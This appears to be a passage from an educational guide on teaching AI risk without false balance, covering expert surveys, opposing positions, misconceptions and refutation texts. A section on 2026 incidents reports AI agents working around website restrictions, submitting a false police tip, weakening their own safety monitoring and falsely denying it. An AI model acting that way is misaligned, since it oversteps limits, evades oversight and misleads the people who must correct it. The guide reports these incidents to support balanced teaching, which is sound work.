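False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The best evidence that well-meaning teachers do this comes from *Climate confusion among U.S. teachers* (Plutzer, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2016), a national survey of 1,500 science teachers in public middle and high schools. Among those who spent an hour or more on recent global warming, 54 percent emphasised the scientific consensus that humans are the main cause. Another 31 percent sent mixed messages by emphasising both the consensus and the claim that many scientists think the causes are natural. A further 10 percent emphasised only the natural explanation, and 5 percent avoided both.

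Outside pressure explains little of this, since only 4.4 percent of teachers reported pressure not to teach climate change. Ignorance of the consensus explains more. Only 30 percent of middle school teachers and 45 percent of high school teachers chose the correct range, 81 to 100 percent, when asked what share of climate scientists think humans are mostly responsible. A teacher who believes that a third of climate scientists disagree will naturally think it fair to teach both sides. But teachers' political outlook predicted how they taught the subject better than any measure of their education or knowledge, so Plutzer and colleagues doubt that more science training would be enough.

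The National Center for Science Education's later survey, *Climate change education in U.S. middle schools*, compares 2014 with 2019. More middle school teachers covered recent warming, and those who did spent an average of 6.5 hours on it, up from 4.4. They were also more likely to emphasise the scientific consensus. The share who told students that many scientists attribute the warming to natural causes did not change. Teachers had become better informed, but also more even-handed on a question where even-handedness misleads students. The share who gave time to views that cast doubt on human responsibility, as a way of managing controversy, rose from 35 to 43 percent.

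How much this affects students is less clear. *How Climate Change Beliefs among U.S. Teachers Do and Do Not Translate* (Stevenson, Peterson and Bradshaw, 2016), which surveyed 24 teachers and 369 students in North Carolina, found no relationship between teachers' beliefs about human causes and those of their students. But only 12 percent of the students had a teacher who recognised that warming is human-caused, so the study had few such classrooms to compare with the rest. *Nearly Half of Teens Can’t Identify What Causes Climate Change* (Prothero, 2025) reports a national survey in which little more than half of American teenagers named human emissions as the biggest contributor. The survey can't show how much of their confusion began in class.

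The climate research applies only partly to AI. It supports checking what specialists think before deciding that a question has two sides, but it does not show that one side is always right. Loss of control, for example, is still an open question. A science teacher who has spent years learning not to "teach both sides" may be tempted to look for an AI equivalent of the climate consensus and teach one confident expert's view as the answer. That would be the opposite mistake to teaching both sides of a settled question, because it would present an open question as settled.

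### Where AI experts agree and disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent.) About two thirds of the respondents were academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters.

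People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tended to agree that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters describe tendencies, and many respondents held some views from each.

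In the most quotable result, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This result is weaker than it sounds, because someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could still agree that researchers should pay attention to the risk. In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

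Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 percent replied, so the 77 percent represents around 85 people. Nobody knows what the roughly 1,000 people who didn't reply think, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. A class can work out how different the true figure could be if those who didn't reply were less worried.

Respondents were more evenly divided on other statements, which makes these open questions among them. Fifty-one percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, 42 percent thought AI that outperforms the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving system.

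Field also asked respondents how well they knew ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that systems with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these make almost any final goal easier to reach. Only 21 percent said they knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

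Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true, but the correlation was only −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. People can also know a theory's terminology well and still be wrong about the theory. Still, the finding shows a weakness in using expert disagreement to decide which questions are controversial. Someone who builds AI systems and someone who studies how they might fail are both experts, and it isn't obvious whose opinion should count for more on loss of control.

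Field then gave each respondent one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article on AI for comparison. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that any reading had an effect. Only 87 people reached this last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Newcomers may be much easier to persuade. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University on the case that AI threatens human extinction. The event included the 13-minute talk, a moderated conversation with counterarguments, and a question session. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Nine of the 15 who had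 known little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

These figures call for caution because Soares gave the talk and helped write the study, the audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. But most school students are newcomers to the subject, so one persuasive speaker, from either side, could change a class's views a lot in one lesson without teaching students to weigh the arguments.

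### Reading the numbers on catastrophe

Students who look up the risk of extinction from AI will find conflicting numbers. The best-known come from a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it is that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Half the researchers said 5 percent or less, while a minority with much higher answers pulled the mean up. A headline writer can accurately report either number.

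*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a third figure, a mean estimate of 14.4 percent for extinction within 100 years, from a 2023 survey of researchers. It warns that "doom" sometimes means extinction and sometimes a permanent loss of power, and concedes that nobody has access to an objective probability. The estimates show what researchers believe. Unlike a weather forecaster's 30 percent, they are not based on a record of past cases.

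Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint from critics of the survey, that speculation about the future distracts people from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This is mostly a claim about priorities, so it belongs with the value questions. It could be right even if the 5 percent figure were correct. Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its methods look weaker than they are. The same page mentions a 2024 round whose results were not yet available. Until a class has newer figures, it should treat the 2023 figures as historical rather than current.

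The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), put it at 0.12 percent. Here too, the answer depends on whether knowledge of AI or skill at prediction counts for more. Because the participants were hand-picked, the study doesn't measure how common either view is.

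The institute now also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed and scale of those effects. Panellists also estimated what share of the panel would later judge that a given scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The institute first reported these answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios, and had to correct the error. Since professional forecasters can make this mistake, students should get into the habit of reading the question before they interpret the percentage.

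A recent round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. That is a different event from extinction or disempowerment, so its results aren't directly comparable with Grace's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a similar split among experts over extinction.

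Some students will ask a chatbot. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave Grace's question to 241 language models from 33 developers. More expensive models gave higher figures, and newer models' answers were closer to each other. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models are trained on much of the same human writing, so they can't be counted as 241 independent experts.

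### Normal technology or a threat to everyone

Two works from 2025 set out the opposing positions more fully than a survey can. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, at the speed of other major technologies, and that people can stay in charge of it.

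Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Invention can be quick, they argue, but hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This gives people time to find faults and write rules. They also doubt that greater intelligence would by itself give a system power over the world, and they expect familiar safeguards to work, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting what they can access. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than take drastic steps against one speculative danger, because such steps could concentrate power in a few hands.

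In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives developers no reliable way to choose an AI system's goals or check what they are. They argue that a system far more capable than people would therefore end up with strange goals that leave no room for human welfare. It would compete with people for resources and win. People normally make technology safe by learning from accidents, but nobody would survive the first big accident with such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop the development of these systems.

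Someone can accept that training is an unreliable way to give a system goals and still side with Narayanan and Kapoor. The disagreement is about whether serious faults would show up early, in systems weak enough to correct, and whether monitoring would still work on a system that understands the monitoring better than the people running it do. It is also about how much power a system can gain through intelligence without anyone's permission.

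A good student can find a weak point in each side's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of earlier technologies, which is a reliable guide only if AI is like them, and the dispute is partly about whether it is. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI with goals nobody intended would have goals that lead it to kill everyone, and most of the evidence for that step is theoretical. New evidence could also weaken either case. Narayanan and Kapoor's would be weaker if hospitals and power grid operators handed decisions to AI much too fast for safety rules to keep up, and Yudkowsky and Soares's would be weaker if AI systems followed instructions more and more faithfully as they became more capable.

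On present evidence, a reasonable, informed person can hold either view, so under the epistemic criterion teachers should present the question as open. But students who hear only these two views will think there are no others. Some of Field's respondents worried about neither killer machines nor slow adoption. One thought the real danger was cumulative damage, such as fake news wearing away a shared view of the world. Another blamed companies that use AI unethically.

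### Misbehaving agents in 2026

In October 2026 two leading developers published accounts of their own systems misbehaving. These accounts make good teaching material because they describe well-established events whose meaning is unsettled.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that in one case from July, a version of Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

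OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the middle of the month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The company then described two more worrying ones. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agent was only pushing too hard to finish its task, but it had no satisfying explanation.

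Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool can read these reports as a list of engineering faults, such as vague instructions and loose permissions, which the companies found and responded to. Someone who sees AI as an uncontrollable agent will notice that the systems got past limits people had set, and that people would rely on monitoring if a more capable system did the same. Both readings fit the facts, but it is dismissive for a student to say the incidents never happened, and it is hype to say they prove that AI wants to escape.

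The companies are the main source for all this, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but they were admitting to embarrassing failures. In the Philadelphia case, the police also publicly criticised the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. It is harder to judge what the companies left out.

### Eight claims, sorted

Hess advises teachers to publish which questions they treat as open or closed, and why. Argument-Centered Education's *Controversy in the Classroom* quotes her view that teachers will decide with more integrity if they do. With AI, publishing also lets a student or parent who knows of newer evidence challenge how a question is classified.

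The table sorts eight claims as they stood in early December 2026. The placements are judgments, and teachers could reasonably disagree about some of them. Researchers have yet to test whether sorting claims this way improves students' judgment about AI risk. Claims with the fastest-changing evidence have the earliest review dates, and a major new finding about any claim should move its review earlier. Value questions also have review dates because the facts people use to answer them can change.

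| Claim | Placement | Reason | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI for scams and fake sexual images. | Settled: true | These harms are happening now and are well documented. | December 2027 |
| AI agents have worked around restrictions on real websites. | Settled: true | Anthropic reported its own model doing so. | June 2027 |
| Those incidents are early signs that people will lose control of AI. | Open | Ordinary faults could explain many of them, but OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for some of its own. | March 2027 |
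| Most AI researchers think AI will probably cause human extinction. | Settled: false | The median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5 percent, even with permanent disempowerment included. | June 2027 |
| The chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is above 1 percent. | Open | The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute collaboration said 20 percent and 0.12 percent. | June 2027 |
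| AI is reducing the number of jobs for beginners. | Open | Evidence up to December 2025 showed signs of this in some occupations, but no effect on overall employment. | March 2027 |
| An outside body should have to approve powerful AI systems before release. | Value question: open | People weigh safety against delay differently, and they also disagree about how much approval would achieve. | June 2027 |
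| It is acceptable to make a fake sexual image of a classmate as a joke. | Value question: settled, no | It seriously wrongs the person shown, and no reasonable argument defends it. | December 2027, for changes in the law only |

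## Correcting misconceptions that feed hype and dismissal

Some of the claims a teacher sorts will be known to be false, and some of her students will believe them anyway. Research on science teaching suggests that giving the right answer once and moving on often fails to change such beliefs, even among able students who can repeat the right answer in a test.

### Why misconceptions survive teaching

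A familiar example is the belief that the hole in the ozone layer causes global warming. The two problems are mostly separate. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, so when it thins, more ultraviolet reaches the ground and raises the risk of skin cancer. The planet is warming mainly because carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases slow the escape of heat. But students hear about both problems in the same lessons, both involve pollution and the Sun, and it seems natural that a hole would let heat in. The idea even contains a little truth, since some of the gases that destroy ozone also trap heat. A student can learn the correct facts about carbon dioxide and still add the ozone hole to her list of causes if nobody tells her that it doesn't belong there.

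Among the eighth-graders in Piri and Yılmaz Tüzün's study, the most common misconceptions were about energy sources and global warming, although they tended to name their teacher as their main source of information about warming. The study can't show whether the teachers passed on the mistakes or only failed to correct them.

In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) tested what happens to a wrong idea after someone learns the right one. They asked 65 American undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could. For half the statements, intuition and science give the same answer, as with "The moon revolves around the Earth." For the other half they conflict, as with "The sun revolves around the Earth," which seems true because the sun appears to move across the sky.

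In all ten subjects tested, the students made more mistakes on statements where intuition and science conflicted. In astronomy, for example, they got 83 percent of the statements right when the two agreed and 66 percent when they conflicted. They were also slower on the conflicting statements, usually by a fraction of a second, and this difference was statistically significant in eight of the ten subjects.

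The delays are more informative than the mistakes, because they remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. Some students may have made mistakes because they never learned the science. On evolution, they got only 47 percent of the conflicting statements right, slightly worse than guessing. A student who answers correctly but hesitates seems to hold both ideas and to be suppressing the old one. Another possibility is that counterintuitive statements, such as "cold pennies are denser than hot pennies", are harder to think about, though the researchers kept the two kinds of statements similar in length and form.

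Scientific American describes a later version of the experiment with 150 students. Occidental College's *Science fact or fiction* reports Shtulman's conclusion from it that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions. Shtulman and his colleagues also tested 48 older adults, averaging 65 years old, and found that the intuitions had lasted more than four decades after people learned the science. Professional expertise doesn't remove them either. In an earlier experiment that Shtulman and Valcarcel recount, biology professors at Yale were slower to classify plants than animals as living things.

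None of the ten subjects was AI. If there is an equivalent intuition about AI, it is probably that anything that talks has a mind, since until recently everything that could hold a conversation had one. A student might then write in September that a chatbot has no motives, and complain in November that it is trying to trick her. This is a guess based on other subjects, but it is a good reason to plan to repeat the correction.

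### How refutation texts work

In a refutation text, the writer states a misconception, says that it is wrong, and explains the correct account. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives an example that begins with the common belief that the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered species. The writer then says this is not true and explains that the final subspecies came off the list in 1999. An ordinary textbook would give only that last fact, and a reader could learn it without noticing that it contradicts something she believes.

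The usual explanation for why this format helps comes from memory research. People keep their old ideas after learning new ones, and the two compete whenever the subject comes up. Reading both together, with the wrong one clearly marked, makes the conflict obvious and makes the correct idea more likely to come to mind later. This fits well with Shtulman and Valcarcel's findings.

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons between refutation texts and other materials that taught the same content, with 3,869 participants in total. Readers of refutation texts scored an average of 0.41 standard deviations higher. This means that an average reader of a refutation text would score higher than about 66 percent of the people who had the other material, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. When they adjusted for the possibility that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished,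 the effect fell to 0.28, or about 61 percent. Their other checks found little sign of this bias, but the six comparisons from dissertations, which students write up whatever they find, averaged only 0.11.

A newer and larger analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024), covered 76 studies and found nearly the same average effect on correct beliefs, 0.37. It found no evidence of a widespread backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the misconception. So teachers needn't avoid naming a wrong idea for fear of planting it, though there is little point in refuting one that nobody in the class holds.

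The effects varied widely around the average. Danielson and colleagues calculated that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.53, a clear disadvantage, to 1.26, a very large advantage. They tested 26 features of the texts, readers and studies, and none explained the differences, so a teacher can't tell in advance how well a text will work in her class. Most of the readers were university students, and most of the studies took place outside ordinary lessons.

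Refutation texts also seem to change beliefs more than attitudes. In the seven studies that measured attitudes, the average effect was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. A text that corrects a student's idea of how AI systems work may leave her as hostile to AI, or as keen on it, as before. This is acceptable in teaching about AI risk, where the aim is to correct a factual error, not to move students towards a particular attitude.

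### How long the effects last

Schroeder and Kucera found no significant decline in the effect over time, but only two of their 44 comparisons tested people after more than a month. Danielson and colleagues describe individual studies with different results. In one, a text corrected a myth about autism at first, but the effect had faded by a later test. In another, an advantage remained six months after the teaching.

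Remembering a correction is also easier than using it somewhere new. In the experiments in *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts*, readers could apply what they had learned to a new text if they read it soon afterwards, but not after a longer delay. A student might still remember a month later that the coin-collecting agent had no malice, yet assume malice when she reads about an AI system that deleted somebody's files.

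Danielson and colleagues recommend refutation texts as a starting point for discussion when students hold a misconception, but explicitly reject teaching science mainly through them. They also distinguish between correcting an isolated fact and changing the larger set of ideas behind it. Someone can learn that vaccines don't cause infertility without understanding viruses any better. Similarly, a student can stop believing that chatbots have feelings and still not understand why chatbots make mistakes.

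### What students believe about AI

There is much less research on students' misconceptions about AI than on their misconceptions about physics or climate. Carrisi, Marras and Vergallo (2025), in *A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education*, gave 31 fifth-graders an eight-hour course on AI, mostly without computers. Before the course, the children mainly associated AI with robots and gadgets, and they commonly attributed emotions and moral superiority to it. The researchers blame the media, a plausible explanation that they didn't test.

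After the course, 23 of the children completed a final test. About three quarters could recognise mistakes by AI systems, but the children had more trouble with questions about whether AI has feelings. These questions were not on the first questionnaire, so the test can't show how much the children improved.

Teachers may learn the most from the course's own materials. To counter the idea that AI is a being with a mind, the course taught that computers follow precisely defined human instructions, that AI does not think, and that its errors come from flaws in human design. The first claim is true of the supermarket scanner and the plant-watering system the children studied, but it is misleading about trained systems, whose rules nobody writes out. A child who remembers only that AI does exactly what people tell it to do has replaced a misconception that feeds hype with one that feeds dismissal.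 Whether AI systems can think is partly a philosophical question, but the course taught one side's answer as fact.

Corrections can also mislead in the opposite direction. Gecker and Bynum (2026), in *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI*, an Associated Press story, quote a technology specialist at Utah's board of education who suggests telling young children that "A program can lie. A robot can lie." Her aim is good, since children should know that a confident answer may be false. But lying means knowing the truth and wanting to hide it, and most chatbot errors can be explained without assuming either. Telling children that "it can be wrong and still sound sure" would be safer.

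Older students have different misconceptions. Some university students think that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, answers questions by searching the web and gives a wrong answer when the search fails. Someone who believes this will assume that the only risk from a chatbot is a bad web page.

### Having students train a small model

The evidence about these older students comes from Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*. Pope and Tedre had students train a language model instead of telling them how one works. The students were taking a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university and had not yet reached machine learning. They first answered two short questions about how and why language models sometimes produce incorrect, implausible or nonsensical text.

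For homework, the students used the Little Language Machine, a program that runs in a web browser and trains a very small language model on the student's own laptop. The student picks some text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, chooses the model's size and starts the training. The model produces random characters at first, but within minutes it usually produces something like coherent text. Students could change the training text or train for longer to see how the output changed. They wrote a short reflection on what they had seen, then answered the original questions again. The sequence took a week.

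Pope and Tedre compared the answers that the 162 students who completed every step gave before and after the homework. Mentions of misconceptions such as a failed web search or a bad translation from English into Finnish fell from 37 to 10. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13 to 38 percent.

This is encouraging for one piece of homework, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many students would have improved after a ten-minute lecture, or after being asked the same question twice and looking up the answer in between. Pope and Tedre didn't test the students again later. If old ideas persist alongside new ones, as Shtulman and Valcarcel's results suggest, some of the 27 mentions that disappeared may have come back by the end of term.

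It is also unclear how well the students understood the large models they use every day. They had just watched a tiny model write nonsense because it was trained on too little text, and many then blamed errors on too little training data. That is right about the homework model. But it is a poor explanation of why a commercial chatbot, trained on an enormous amount of text, refers to a book that doesn't exist, so some students may have replaced one wrong explanation with a more sophisticated one.

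The participants were also university students on a computing course, and the questions were about errors, not risk. A class of fifteen-year-olds might learn less from the exercise, or conclude that language models are toys that imitate Shakespeare badly. A teacher who uses it should spend a few minutes afterwards explaining that commercial developers train far larger models, train them further by scoring their answers, and often let them use other software. The exercise still seems worth trying because it works on cheap laptops, sends no student data anywhere, and lets students see for themselves that training, not a list of rules, produces a model's behaviour.

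### Separating errors from positions experts hold

Refutation texts are suitable only for claims known to be false. Few readers have time to object, and the format presents one side as simply wrong. Schroeder and Kucera themselves ask how refutation texts would work for subjects without a clear scientific answer. AI is a difficult subject for them because a false claim about it often sounds much like one that some experts defend.

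About a third of the experts in Field's survey, typically those who see AI as a controllable tool, agreed that people can always switch AI off, so a teacher can't mark a student wrong for agreeing too. But students often mean the cruder claim that AI can't do serious harm because people can unplug it. This is false because somebody has to notice the problem first, as the delay over Claude's false tip in Philadelphia showed, and switching a system off doesn't undo what it has already done.

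The claim that a language model only repeats its training data also resembles a view that experts can reasonably hold. *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, a guide for teachers, calls language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they imitate patterns in language by calculating probabilities, and says that they don't understand language as people do. This view doesn't imply that a model can produce only sentences or ideas that somebody has already written down.

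The belief that AI must be conscious or malicious to be dangerous mostly feeds hype, because a student who holds it will treat every report of harm as evidence that a machine has become conscious. It can also feed dismissal, since another student may reason that machines aren't conscious, so there is nothing to worry about. The same text can correct both students because they share a false premise.

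The table separates the errors from the nearby questions that teachers should leave open.

| Misconception | Mainly feeds | What is wrong with it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous only if it is conscious or malicious. | Hype | A system can do harm because its training or instructions didn't match what people wanted. | Whether an AI system could be conscious |
| AI is morally better than people because it is neutral. | Hype | Systems learn from human writing and human scores, including the prejudices in them. | Whether AI could one day help people make better moral decisions |
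| AI means robots. | Both | Most AI systems are software without a body, and software can do harm, as in scams. | How much robots will add to the risk |
| AI can't do serious harm because people can switch it off. | Dismissal | People may notice too late, and switching a system off doesn't undo the harm. | Whether people could always switch off much more capable systems |
| A language model only repeats its training data. | Dismissal | Models have produced correct results that nobody had written before. | Whether models understand what they produce |

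The beliefs in the first column come partly from the studies above and partly from common arguments about AI. Nobody has measured how many school students hold each one, so a teacher should ask her own class which they hold before deciding which to correct.

### Corrections that go out of date

Corrections go out of date as quickly as other claims about AI. One speaker on AI told WRTV, an American television station, that everything he had presented in September "seems prehistoric."

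The problem is worst for demonstrations of AI failure, which are popular because they are quick and funny. Gecker and Bynum describe an August 2026 training session in Charleston, South Carolina, where the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool to create a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and it showed a country called "Africa" where Libya should have been. Teachers gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff, whose organisation trains schools in using AI, recommended the demonstration for teaching students not to trust these tools too much.

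Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

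Both events happened, and they don't contradict each other. The map shows that an AI tool can produce confident nonsense on a task that a ten-year-old with an atlas could do, and the proof shows that an AI system guided by an expert can help solve a mathematical problem that had gone unsolved for more than 160 years. People usually expect someone who can do advanced mathematics to be able to spell Egypt, but that expectation is a poor guide to AI. A class that sees only the map will probably conclude that AI is stupid, while one that hears only about the proof may conclude that it is always right.

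The map demonstration therefore supports teaching students to check what AI produces. The course for students in Charleston advises this, and the advice will remain good even if the next tool draws a perfect map. The demonstration doesn't support a claim about what AI can't do. If a teacher makes such a claim and the tool then labels every country correctly in front of the class, her students will have a reason to distrust her other warnings.

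Seeing AI make mistakes can also make students less impressed by it without making them better at judging when to trust it. In an opinion piece for Education Week (2026), a teacher reports that students steadily lost their awe of AI as they learned how much its answers needed checking. That is probably healthy for students who trusted it too much. But a student who goes from believing everything a chatbot tells her to believing nothing will now reject its correct answers.

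Even correct explanations can become outdated. Pope and Tedre count the belief that a language model searches the web as a misconception, and a model working alone doesn't search. But many chatbots can now use a search tool, so a student who says "it looked that up" may be right about the product on her phone. *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* warns that such systems have no way to ensure that their output is true. That warning is still useful for a chatbot answering from memory, but developers can now connect models to proof checkers, and the Riemann proof passed one.

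A teacher can record the date and tool for every demonstration and repeat the demonstration on the morning of the lesson. She can also ask students to predict the result and say how sure they are, so that the lesson is useful whether the tool fails or succeeds. Showing one surprising failure alongside one surprising success also helps.

### A refutation text for each direction

The first text below corrects a misconception that feeds hype.

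> Many people think that an AI system has to become conscious, or start to hate us, before it can be dangerous. When they read that an AI system has broken a safety rule, they conclude that it must have woken up and turned against people.
>
> This is wrong. An AI system can do harm without feeling anything or wishing anyone ill, so harm is not a sign that it has a mind.
>
> Developers train AI systems by scoring what they do and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may not match what people really want. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the old place, because going there had always earned a high score. It had nothing against the researchers. If a system that orders medicines for a hospital had a fault like this, patients could be hurt.
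>
> So when you read that an AI system has broken a rule, ask what people told it to do, what its training rewarded and what it had access to. Experts still disagree about whether AI could ever be conscious, and about how dangerous future systems will be. But you don't need to answer the first question to think about the second.
>
> *Last checked: December 2026*

The second corrects a misconception that feeds dismissal.

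> Many people think that an AI chatbot can only repeat what was in its training data. If that were true, AI could never do anything new, and we could ignore warnings about what it might do in future.
>
> This is wrong. AI systems can produce correct results that nobody has written down before.
>
> A language model learns from a huge amount of text, but it doesn't usually find a stored page and read it out. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, and the model uses them to build an answer piece by piece. Sometimes the answer does copy a passage from the training data. But the model can also combine what it has learned in new ways. In November 2026, a mathematician working with the AI system Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that people had been trying to solve since 1859. There was no earlier proof to copy, and a computer checked every step.
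>
> This doesn't mean that AI is always right. In August 2026, an AI tool drew a map of the world that labelled Egypt "Sopth". It also doesn't prove that AI understands mathematics as people do, or that it will escape human control. Experts still disagree about those questions. But if someone warns you about what an AI system could do, "it only copies" is not a good enough answer.
>
> *Last checked: December 2026*

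Each text follows the three steps and ends with what the correction does not settle. Most refutation texts leave this last part out, and including it may slightly weaken the effect by giving readers more to remember. It is still worth including for AI, because without it readers could conclude from the first text that AI is only a badly adjusted machine, and from the second that it can do anything.

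The first text should stay useful longer because it relies on how training works and on an experiment that has already happened. The second relies on recent news, so in a year a teacher may need to replace the map example with a newer failure. Neither text has been tested with students. A teacher could check their effect by giving the class an unfamiliar news story about an AI system a month later, asking why the system did what it did, and seeing whether students return to the old explanation.

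## Choosing the teacher's role and the reading material

Explaining what is true can correct a false belief about AI, but it can't settle an open question such as whether people could lose control of AI. Students will still ask the teacher what she thinks, so she needs to decide beforehand what to say. She also has to choose the readings and perhaps a visiting speaker, which may influence the class more than her opinion does.

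### Five possible roles

In *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986), Thomas Kelly described four roles a teacher can take. Under exclusive partiality, she presents one view as correct and gives the others little or no hearing. Under exclusive neutrality, she keeps controversial questions out of her lessons. Under neutral impartiality, she gives competing views a fair hearing and doesn't share her own. Under committed impartiality, she also gives them a fair hearing but says what she thinks, without trying to win students over. Kelly considered committed impartiality the most defensible.

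Lawrence Stenhouse, a British curriculum researcher, favoured having the teacher act as a neutral chair, who keeps order and brings the class back to the evidence but takes no side. Living Democracy's guide *Managing controversial issues in the classroom* recommends a similar role when students are well informed and the discussion is evenly balanced. If most students agree, it suggests that the teacher play devil's advocate and argue against them, whatever the teacher believes.

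Suppose a student asks, "Do you think we'll lose control of AI?"

| Role | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| Exclusive partiality | "Yes, and by Friday you'll see why." |
| Exclusive neutrality | "That isn't science, so we won't be discussing it." |
| Neutral impartiality | "I'd rather not say. How would someone who disagrees with you answer?" |
| Neutral chair | "Who has some evidence on that?" |
| Committed impartiality | "I think it's unlikely, but I'm not sure, and some people who know more than I do think I'm wrong. What have I missed?" |

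These roles are for open questions. In *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, Paula McAvoy (2017) points out that a teacher who corrects a student's denial of the Holocaust is not sharing a political view. Similarly, a teacher who says that criminals use AI for scams is reporting a fact and has no reason to hold back. By the epistemic criterion, exclusive partiality is wrong for an open question because it presents the question as settled. Exclusive neutrality leaves students to form their views on AI risk from whatever they see on their phones.

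### Which roles teachers prefer

*Identifying Pre- and In-service Teachers' Stances on Teaching Socioscientific Issues* (Ozcan-Ermis and Hervé, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, half of them from the United States, and found three kinds of teacher. Excluders avoid socioscientific issues, neutrals either hide their opinions or try to present every side, and disclosers say what they think, sometimes in order to persuade. Neutrals were the most common. Only three studies described teachers who disclosed a view without trying to persuade students. In one of these, 323 trainee teachers in Turkey chose among four roles. 58 percent preferred to guide a balanced discussion without giving their own view, and 26 percent preferred committed impartiality, which means sharing their view without trying to persuade students.

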